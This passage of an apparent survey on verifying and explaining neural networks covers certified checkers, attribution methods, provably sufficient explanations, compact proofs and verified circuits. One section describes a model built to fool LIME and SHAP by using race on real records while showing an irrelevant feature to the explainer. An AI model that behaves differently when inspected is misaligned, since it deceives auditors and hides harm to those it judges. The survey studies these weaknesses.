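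One can prove once that the certifier itself is correct instead of checking every answer. Tobler and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz certifier, whose check is short enough to make the proof feasible. Because they used exact fractions, computing the spectral norms in preparation took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its errors. These networks have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 units, much larger than TorchLean's single-layer example.

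Murray's proofs are machine-checked in Rocq, another proof assistant, but the certifier that produced the results is about 2,000 lines of ordinary Python. The proofs show that the method is sound, but a coding error could still produce a false certificate. To reduce that risk, Murray compared part of the program's output with that of the verified certifier and found an exact match on three networks.

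### Why a checkable proof is a form of transparency

Without a checkable proof, an outsider who reads "proved" has to trust the verifier, the people who wrote it and the people who ran it. Publishing the verifier's code helps only if someone can review it. A checkable proof makes most of this trust unnecessary. For example, PyRAT is closed-source and an AI coding agent wrote Vibecheck, but if either tool produced checkable proofs, outsiders could confirm its results without seeing or understanding its code. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

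Murray developed the Rocq proofs about the method with AI assistants. Rocq checks every step, so a reader who doubts the AI's work can focus on the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the theorems, which Murray audited by hand. An error there would matter because a proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem describes the intended network.

An outsider who has the weights, the specification and the proof can check the result without knowing what any unit in the network does. To know that the result applies to the deployed program, the outsider also needs evidence that the program uses those weights and the arithmetic the proof assumes.

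## Explaining single decisions, with and without proof

A certificate shows that a prediction cannot change within a region, but not which parts of the input the prediction depends on. A doctor who reads "malignant", or an engineer investigating a misread road sign, usually wants to know which parts mattered. Most tools for identifying them give no proof, but others use the verifiers from earlier sections to prove that certain features of an input are enough to determine the prediction.

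### Scoring each input

Feature-attribution methods score each input feature, such as a pixel, by its influence on one output. A gradient map uses the rate at which the output changes with each feature. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the network on many altered copies of the input, fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats all features as unknown and then reveals them one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

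These methods give different results even on the small network from the earlier sections. Suppose its margin is now m = 1.5 − h1 − h2 instead of 2.5 − h1 − h2. At the input (−1, 0), m = 1.5, so the network predicts class A. It no longer predicts A on the whole square, because m = −0.5 at (1, 0).

A gradient map gives both inputs a score of 0, because both ReLUs are inactive at (−1, 0) and small changes have no effect. LIME gives the same scores if its altered copies stay close to (−1, 0). If the copies cover the whole square evenly and are weighted equally, LIME gives −1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

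For SHAP, suppose an unknown input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The average margin is then 0.83 with neither input known, 1.5 with only x1 known, 1.0 with only x2 known, and 1.5 with both known. Learning x1 raises the average margin by 0.67 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is the average of the two, 0.58. Learning x2 raises it by 0.17 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.08. The score of x2 is above zero even though x2 cannot affect the margin once x1 is −1, because SHAP also counts the order in which x2 is learned while x1 is still unknown.

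An exact SHAP score is an average over sets of features. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, so people normally estimate the scores. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the exact scores, which can also be used to test the estimators.

### How scores can mislead

LIME and SHAP run the network on artificial inputs, such as a loan application that combines one person's age with another's income. A dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses race alone when the input looks like a real record, and an irrelevant feature when the input looks artificial. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, which ranked the irrelevant feature first even though the model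 judged every real defendant by race.

Some gradient-based saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed, while plain gradient maps did change, as they should.

Explanations can also fail when the developer is honest and the method is good. Suppose a model has one input x between −1 and 1, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. The functions f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0 at that point and average 0 over the range, so SHAP gives x a score of 0 for all three. We therefore can't tell from the score whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general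 version of this result for every method whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. For model classes as rich as neural networks, such scores can be no better than guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature.

Defenders of attribution have reasonable replies. Slack's attack needs someone who sets out to deceive, and it gets harder if the altered copies look realistic, because the model can then no longer tell them from real inputs. A score of 0 for f(x) = x is also correct for what SHAP measures, which is how the output compares with its average. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone states the exact question, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs often answers it. Attribution also works on networks far too large for any verifier,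 and LIME needs only black-box access. Still, a high score is not a guarantee, although users often read it as one.

### Explanations that a verifier can prove

A sufficient explanation is a set S of features which, once fixed, guarantee the prediction:

for all x′ in the region with x′_i = x_i for every i in S: class(x′) = class(x).

The features outside S can take any values the region allows. If S is empty, the statement is ordinary local robustness. If S contains every feature, the statement is trivially true, so the aim is to find a small S.

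Two older methods, Anchors and SIS, look for such sets by sampling values of the free features. As with failed attacks, finding no counterexample in a sample does not prove that none exists. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked both methods' results on 100 images from each of three datasets. Only 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets were sufficient for handwritten digits, and only 3% and 0% for CIFAR-10 photographs.

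A verifier can replace the sampling. The standard algorithm is greedy:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature, along with any already free, and ask the verifier whether the prediction can change.
3. If it cannot, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature.

On the small network, suppose the region is the whole square and the algorithm frees x2 first. While x1 stays at −1, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 0. Both ReLUs therefore return 0 and m stays at 1.5, so the algorithm leaves x2 free. It then frees x1, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 0), where m = −0.5, so x1 has to stay fixed. The explanation is x1 alone. Fixing only x2 would not be sufficient, because (1, 0) leaves x2 unchanged.

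One pass through the features is enough. Freeing more features only adds inputs to the allowed set, so a counterexample that made the algorithm keep a feature fixed is still a counterexample later.

The order can still affect the result. At the input (0.5, 0.7), m = 0.3. Suppose each feature can vary by up to 0.2. If either feature is fixed, m is at least 0.1, but if both vary, m can fall to −0.1, at (0.7, 0.9). The algorithm therefore returns x2 as the explanation if it frees x1 first, and x1 if it frees x2 first. Both answers are correct. This is also why a program can't test each feature separately and then free all those that passed.

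### The link with adversarial examples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) sets out a duality between sufficient explanations and adversarial examples. For every adversarial example in the region, a sufficient explanation must fix at least one feature that the example changes. Otherwise, the example would match the original input on every fixed feature and still change the prediction. Conversely, a set of features that includes at least one changed feature from every adversarial example is sufficient, because fixing those features excludes all the adversarial examples.

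It leads to a second algorithm, which finds the smallest explanation. The algorithm collects adversarial examples, picks the smallest set of features that includes a changed feature from each, and uses a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is not, the algorithm adds the verifier's counterexample to the collection and repeats the process. On the small network at (−1, 0), the first guess is the empty set. The verifier returns (1, 0), which changes only x1, so the next guess is x1, and the verifier proves it sufficient. On a larger network, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

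Ordinary attacks can also save verifier time. If an attack succeeds after the greedy algorithm frees one more pixel, that pixel must stay fixed. A program can run this test on all remaining pixels in parallel and safely fix every one for which the attack succeeds, although it cannot safely free pixels in parallel.

### Smallest and irreducible explanations

The greedy algorithm returns an irreducible explanation, one from which no feature can be dropped. It needs about one query per feature, or 784 for a small digit image. Each query is a robustness problem and may take exponential time.

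An irreducible explanation need not be the smallest. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example with three features in which fixing x2 and x3 together is sufficient but fixing either alone is not. Fixing x1 alone is also sufficient, but an algorithm that frees x1 first returns the larger explanation, x2 and x3.

Finding the smallest explanation is harder than proving robustness. A robustness proof concerns one statement about every input in a region. Finding the smallest explanation requires deciding whether there is a set of at most B features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same for every value of the others. Questions of this form, "is there" followed by "for every", belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, for general networks, the problem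 is at least as hard as any in that class. Under standard assumptions, even a program that got instant answers to verification queries would need exponentially many queries in the worst case. A 784-pixel image has 2^784 possible sets of pixels, a number with 237 digits.

### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett applied the greedy algorithm to image classifiers in 2023 with VeriX, which frees pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), these methods could compute irreducible explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, the explanations were sufficient but might include unnecessary pixels.

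*Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes each query easier. It merges neurons that behave alike into one whose output is an interval wide enough to cover them all. The smaller network is a relaxation of the original, so any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, the method runs the counterexample on the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the pixel stays fixed. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, and the method splits some of the merged neurons and retries. This cut the average time per digit from 208 to 122 seconds, and the time per traffic sign from six and a half hours to under three hours.

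FAME frees many pixels with one calculation. It uses CROWN's linear bounds to put an upper limit on how far each pixel can reduce the margin, whatever the other free pixels do. Pixels can be freed together if these worst-case reductions total no more than the margin allows. If the margin allows a reduction of 10 and three pixels could reduce it by up to 2, 3 and 7, the first two can be freed together, but adding the third would bring the total to 12. The bounds would be too loose if every pixel could vary from the start, so the method first limits how many may vary and recomputes the bounds after each batch. On a small convolutional digit classifier, this left 122 features fixed after 5.6 seconds, while VeriX+ alone left 160 after 57 seconds. FAME's set may contain unnecessary features, but it was still smaller because VeriX+ had reached a larger irreducible set. On one of the four networks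 compared, FAME's explanations were larger, averaging 333 features against 313.

FaVeX, a tool by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, reuses work from one query to the next, since successive queries differ by only a pixel or so. It starts each branch-and-bound search from the splits that worked for the previous query. It also starts each attack from the point where the previous attack came closest to a misclassification, and changes only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs, it was up to 16 times as fast as a VeriX+-style search with the same verifier.

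The usual definition of an explanation did not give useful results on a network with 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, explaining a digit took about four hours on average, and the average explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels and included them all because it ran out of time, so the explanations reflected the verifier's limits more than the network's behavior.

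FaVeX can instead label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find because more of the image can change. For the same digits, the new explanations contained 207 pixels with counterexamples and 249 unknown ones, and took 74 minutes. Fixing both groups still guarantees the prediction. However, a counterexample for one of the 207 may also change unknown pixels, so it does not prove that the pixel would matter if the unknown ones stayed fixed.

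The table gives average results for several networks. They come from tests with different machines, images and values of ε, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Images | Nonlinear units | L-infinity ε | Fixed pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged neurons | Digits | 1,400 | 0.01 | 153 of 784 | 95 seconds |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Digits | 20 | 0.05 | 224 of 784 | 14 seconds |
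| FaVeX | Digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| FaVeX | Digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| FaVeX with unknown pixels | Digits | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| FaVeX with unknown pixels | CIFAR-10 photographs | 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

FAME's averages exclude images on which the network is robust without any fixed pixels. This partly explains its larger figure for the network with 20 units. Each row for the network with 230,000 units is based on only three images, and that network had undergone certified training.

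### Networks built to be easy to explain

A different architecture can make even the smallest explanation feasible. A neural additive model computes

b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn),

where each f is a small network that receives only one feature. Freeing feature i can lower the total by at most a certain amount, its worst-case drop, and the drops of different features simply add up. The smallest explanation therefore comes from freeing the features with the smallest drops first, until the next one would exceed the margin.

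Suppose the margin is 6.5 and four features have drops of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The first three drops add up to 6, so those features can all be free, and the explanation is the fourth feature alone. A greedy search that freed the fourth feature first would have a margin of only 0.5 left and would have to fix the other three. Its explanation would be irreducible but three times as large.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) turned this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows the limits on each drop only until the order of the features is clear, and then a binary search finds how many features can be left free to vary. With 1,000 features, the search takes about ten queries. On a breast cancer dataset, the algorithm found the smallest explanations, which had 4 features on average, in 36 seconds. The usual greedy search took over ten minutes and returned 16 to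 17 features. On a credit risk dataset, the algorithm was slower than the greedy search, at 318 seconds against 250, but returned 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

Additive models are popular because people can plot each f and read the curve. Even for these models, sampling was unreliable, because a curve can dip between two sampled points. When explanations came from evaluating each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of calling a verifier, only 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on the other passed a later check for sufficiency.

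Additive models, however, cannot represent interactions between features. In the small network, the effect of x2 depends on x1, so no additive model computes the same function. Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing components to depend on a few features at once brings back the full Σ₂ᵖ hardness, even with a fixed limit on how many features each component uses.

They then found two ways around it. If the features fall into small groups that interact only within the group, one can treat each group as a unit, and the drops of different groups add up again. This gave smaller explanations than greedy search on all nine tabular datasets. On the same credit-risk data, the explanations contained 21% of the features on average, against 55% or more, and took 12 minutes instead of about 50.

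The second way is to impose a stricter condition than sufficiency. Suppose two components share the feature x2. When x2 changes from 0 to 1, the first goes from −2 to 3 and the second from 3 to −2, so their sum is always 1. The stricter condition allows x2 to take a different value in each component, which gives a worst-case sum of −4. An explanation that meets this condition is always sufficient, but it may include features it doesn't need. This method produced smaller explanations than greedy search on four of the nine datasets.

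### What the fixed pixels do and do not mean

An explanation with 457 of 784 pixels excludes less than half the image, and few people could tell from it why the network made its decision. Explanations are this large partly because verifiers run out of time, as happened with the 452 unresolved pixels, so faster tools may produce smaller ones.

Even with a faster tool, the explanation will still depend on the region. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation of a digit from 59 pixels to 219, with the same images, network and predictions. In the small network at (−1, 0), the explanation is x1 if each input may vary by 1.5 or more. Below that radius the network is robust, so no feature needs fixing and the explanation is empty. Where a network is locally robust, this kind of explanation therefore doesn't show how the network reaches its answer.

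A pixel is also free only for changes within the region. For one traffic sign, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that the red ring seemed unimportant, because the method could free its pixels even with the smallest merged network. But ε was 0.01, so the proof covers changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. It does not show that the network would recognise the sign with the ring painted over.

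Ordinary sufficient explanations also do not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) describes a stop sign for which the network's nearest alternative is "no passing". A VeriX-style explanation then mostly reflects that alternative, while an engineer may care far more about confusion with "60 km/h". The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class, then ranks the pixels by their influence on that class. It finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary by ε without the dangerous class scoring higher than the predicted one. Because all other pixels stay fixed and other classes are ignored, this guarantee is narrower than local robustness. It is useful for comparing specific risks, but it does not show that the sign's classification is safe overall.

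A sufficient explanation, like a robustness certificate, can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. It helps catch the error only if a person looks at the fixed pixels and realises that those pixels should not have determined the prediction.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

Experiments with unproved explanations give little reason to assume that people will notice when a prediction is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with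 25% for random guessing.

Showing people the whole model can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's features and weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model made large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw its features and weights were less able to notice and correct these errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

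In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

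Explanations did help in one setting. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with an AI's advice. When the maze was hard, explanations that made the advice easy to check led people to follow wrong advice less often.

None of these experiments used proved explanations, so their results apply to such explanations only by analogy. With a proof, the reader no longer has to wonder whether the listed features determine the network's answer, but must still judge whether they should. A doctor can do that for four measurements in a breast cancer record, but hardly for 457 pixels.

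## Using knowledge of a network's internals to prove more

Someone who understands how a network works can sometimes prove a property with much less calculation than a verifier needs. In the small network from the earlier sections, m = 2.5 − h1 − h2, and branch and bound needed three cases to show that h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on the square. But a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its input, so h1 + h2 is the largest of four numbers: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, so h1 + h2 doesn't either. For a trained network, this understanding has to come from mechanistic interpretability, working out the mechanism from the weights.

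### A network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this kind of understanding shortens proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer had no ReLU layers and a single attention step, which gives each item in a list a weight, with the weights adding to 1, and combines information from the items in those proportions.

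The property to prove was a lower limit on accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Unlike local robustness, this property covers every input the network can receive, but it allows some errors.

The researchers first worked out the network's mechanism. The attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so a number ten below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 of the largest number's weight. The network then copies whatever it attends to. A number's position in the list and a direct path that bypasses attention hardly matter.

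They then compared 102 ways of proving the accuracy limit. The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and requires no knowledge of how the network works. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the list that mixes them. For the list 5, 9, 63, 20, the simpler lists include 5, 5, 63, 20 and 9, 9, 63, 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64 numbers) instead of its fourth power.

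"Sub-cubic" proofs also use the learned mechanism. Since numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, the proof can assume the worst about all of them at once instead of checking each one. But assuming the worst separately for each part of the network can make the bound much looser. For example, if one part contributes y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes −y plus an error of at most 0.1, the separate minimums add up to −10.1, although the true minimum is −0.1. Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the "mean+diff trick", which moves the predictable part of the second contribution, −y, into the first before taking minimums.

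The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained numbers", the paper's measure of missing understanding, is how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
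| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic with mean+diff trick | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without it | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row, so the lower figures reflect lists for which the proof could not show that the network's answer was correct, not errors by the network. Proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the assumed mechanism more closely.

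Most of the reduction in work came from fairly shallow knowledge. The cubic proof relies mainly on how this type of transformer is built, and it cut the work by a factor of about four million while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the full learned mechanism cut the work by a further factor of 16 but weakened the guarantee by another 25 points. This tradeoff would change with a larger vocabulary, because the gap between cubic and quadratic growth widens, but brute force and the cubic proof are both feasible at this size.

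### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a network's mechanism always leaves something out, and a proof based on it must cover the worst case for whatever is missing. Many small unexplained effects may largely cancel in practice, but unless their signs are calculated, the proof must allow for all of them adding up, as the effects of the pixel changes in an adversarial example do. Calculating the signs would require the work that the explanation was meant to avoid.

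Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several matrices and is very close to a simple pattern. When they replaced each factor with its own simple pattern and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors do not build up.

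Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It interpreted the ReLU layer, which earlier analyses had left unexplained, as carrying out numerical integration (approximating the area under a curve by a sum), and supported this interpretation with a formal proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine operations such as rotations. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends testing explanations this way in general, because a vague or inaccurate explanation does not yield a short proof of a good bound.

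Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of the first as combinations of a few "features" from a shared list. If e(l) is the limit on the description's error at layer l, then

e(l) ≤ K(l)·e(l − 1) + t(l),

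where K(l) is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t(l) is the new error that arises because the features do not pass through the layer independently. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at each of ten layers, the limit reaches about 10. The paper obtained informative bounds for individual layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but none for the whole model.

Guided by the formula, the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, to make a single feature account for most of each neuron's input. That feature's average share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description, but raising the share further made the description worse.

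### Circuits with guarantees

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. To test a candidate, they patch the activations outside it, replacing them with other values such as zeros or averages. If the output barely changes on a sample of inputs, they accept the circuit.

Sampling can miss a circuit's failures. For example, a circuit for the small network might contain only h1, with h2 patched to 0. On the square of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.6), this circuit matches the network exactly at the centre, where h2 is already 0, but differs from it by 0.1 at the corner (0.6, 0.5), where h2 is 0.1. If the permitted difference is 0.05, the circuit fails on about 3% of the square, and a few random tests would probably miss that region.

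Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to rule out such failures. They define two guarantees for a circuit C of a network f with a permitted difference δ. A circuit is input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

with everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen values. It is patching-robust if, at given reference inputs, the output stays within δ of the original whichever activations the rest of the network takes from inputs in the region. This second guarantee answers the complaint that zeros and averages are arbitrary choices.

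Verifiers normally handle one network, so Hadad and colleagues build a larger one that contains the original and a copy reduced to the circuit. For input robustness, both networks receive the same input. For patching robustness, the original receives any input in the region and passes its activations to the non-circuit parts of the copy, which receives the reference input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, must then prove that the difference between the outputs never exceeds δ. A greedy search removes one component at a time and restores it if the proof fails.

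The table compares this with the same search using sampled inputs. The components are neurons for digits and convolutional filters (groups of units that apply one pattern across the image) for the rest. "Sampled circuits that hold" is the share of circuits found with sampled inputs that also met the condition on the whole region.

| Images | Average size, sampling | Average size, verified | Sampled circuits that hold | Average time, verified |
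|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. For patching, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages held over the whole region, and the verified search took up to 90 minutes on average. The largest circuits had about 66 filters. All the networks were small image classifiers of the kind used to compare verifiers.

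Here verification supports interpretability, not the other way round. Each query involves both the network and its copy, so it is usually at least as hard as verifying the network alone. A certified circuit could still save work later. If its scores are always within δ of the network's, and its margin stays above 2δ, the network's prediction cannot change either. Because the circuit has to be certified first, this would save work overall only if someone had many questions about the same region.

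### Finding circuits and choosing among them

The greedy search can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which two components cancel each other. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit but removing both does not, so a search that removes one at a time keeps them. They proved that this cannot happen if the search requires both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs also counts as a permitted patch. Under these conditions, adding components never breaks a circuit, and no component or group of components can be removed from the final circuit, though it may still not be the smallest possible.

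Finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are NP-hard, some belong to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ, and many remain hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Weaker goals are easier. For example, finding a circuit with at least one indispensable component takes a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size, although each test may be a hard verification query.

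There is also usually more than one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but more than one explanation remained.

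Pretrained language models show something similar. Cammarata reports that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) ran comparable experiments on three smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. Changing all 12 flipped the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

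Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a standard check can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so the neurons apparently carried no information about the particular city. The choice of analysis also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that evidence from the search for circuits did not hold up when it varied seven reasonable choices in that search.

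*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the search itself more stable by repeating it many times on random subsets of the example images and keeping the components that appear in nearly all runs. Suppose each run deletes 90% of the images and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone changes five images, each run has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of excluding all five, so the change can affect at most 41% of runs and the component still appears in a majority. The method works on image classifiers and on the language model GPT-2, and its circuits were often smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar images. The certificate holds with a stated confidence and covers how the circuit depends on the examples, not whether it is the only circuit.

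If a behaviour has several valid circuits, a proof can use any one of them. But disabling one circuit does not show that the behaviour is gone, because another part of the network may still produce it.

### Estimates that can be revised

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid the build-up of errors is to give up worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, is trying to develop this alternative. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights by treating quantities as unrelated unless they know of a connection. They would revise the estimate if they later found one.

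In the small network, let x1 and x2 be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they can also fall outside the square. We can calculate from the weights alone that h1 + h2 has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 1.17. If we assume the sum is roughly normal, it exceeds 2.5, making m negative, with probability 12.0%. This underestimates the exact probability, which is 13.3%. Sampling about 700 random runs of the network would typically give an error of the same size. The estimate from the weights requires no runs, but it comes with no bound on its error.

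Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly find no failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended procedure, which is to detect structure as it forms during training, use it to better estimate how often the network fails catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate.

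ARC's central conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that such an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conjecture and reports progress on random networks and on trained networks with two layers. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) reports estimates of average output that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) adds methods for problems such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles, which also involve no learning. ARC has also opened a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*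 (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026). The contest starts with random ReLU networks of eight hidden layers with 256 units each.

The latest results are mixed. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/n after n samples, so its sum over all n grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite, which would require its error to fall slightly faster than 1/n. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report estimators that achieve a finite sum for several problems, but also a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and they checked it in Lean. They consider it only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which it does not contradict.

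They also call the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem. They had hoped to use beating sampling as a criterion in place of the word "mechanistic", which still has no formal definition. But some improved sampling methods also beat ordinary sampling in this way without using any mechanism. Even if the principle is true, an estimated failure rate is an average over a stated distribution of inputs, so it does not bound what an attacker can find.

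### How complete an explanation can be

Both compact proofs and ARC's estimates need an account of almost everything that matters in a network, and such accounts exist only for very small networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. When it was released in January 2026, the largest network in it that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and one with 432 was still not understood despite substantial effort. By comparison, verifiers in the 2026 competition proved narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters without anyone understanding it.

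Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies far larger models, no longer has fully explaining them as its main goal. Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of current safety work, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and investigating its causes. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading their output reveals less. The team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

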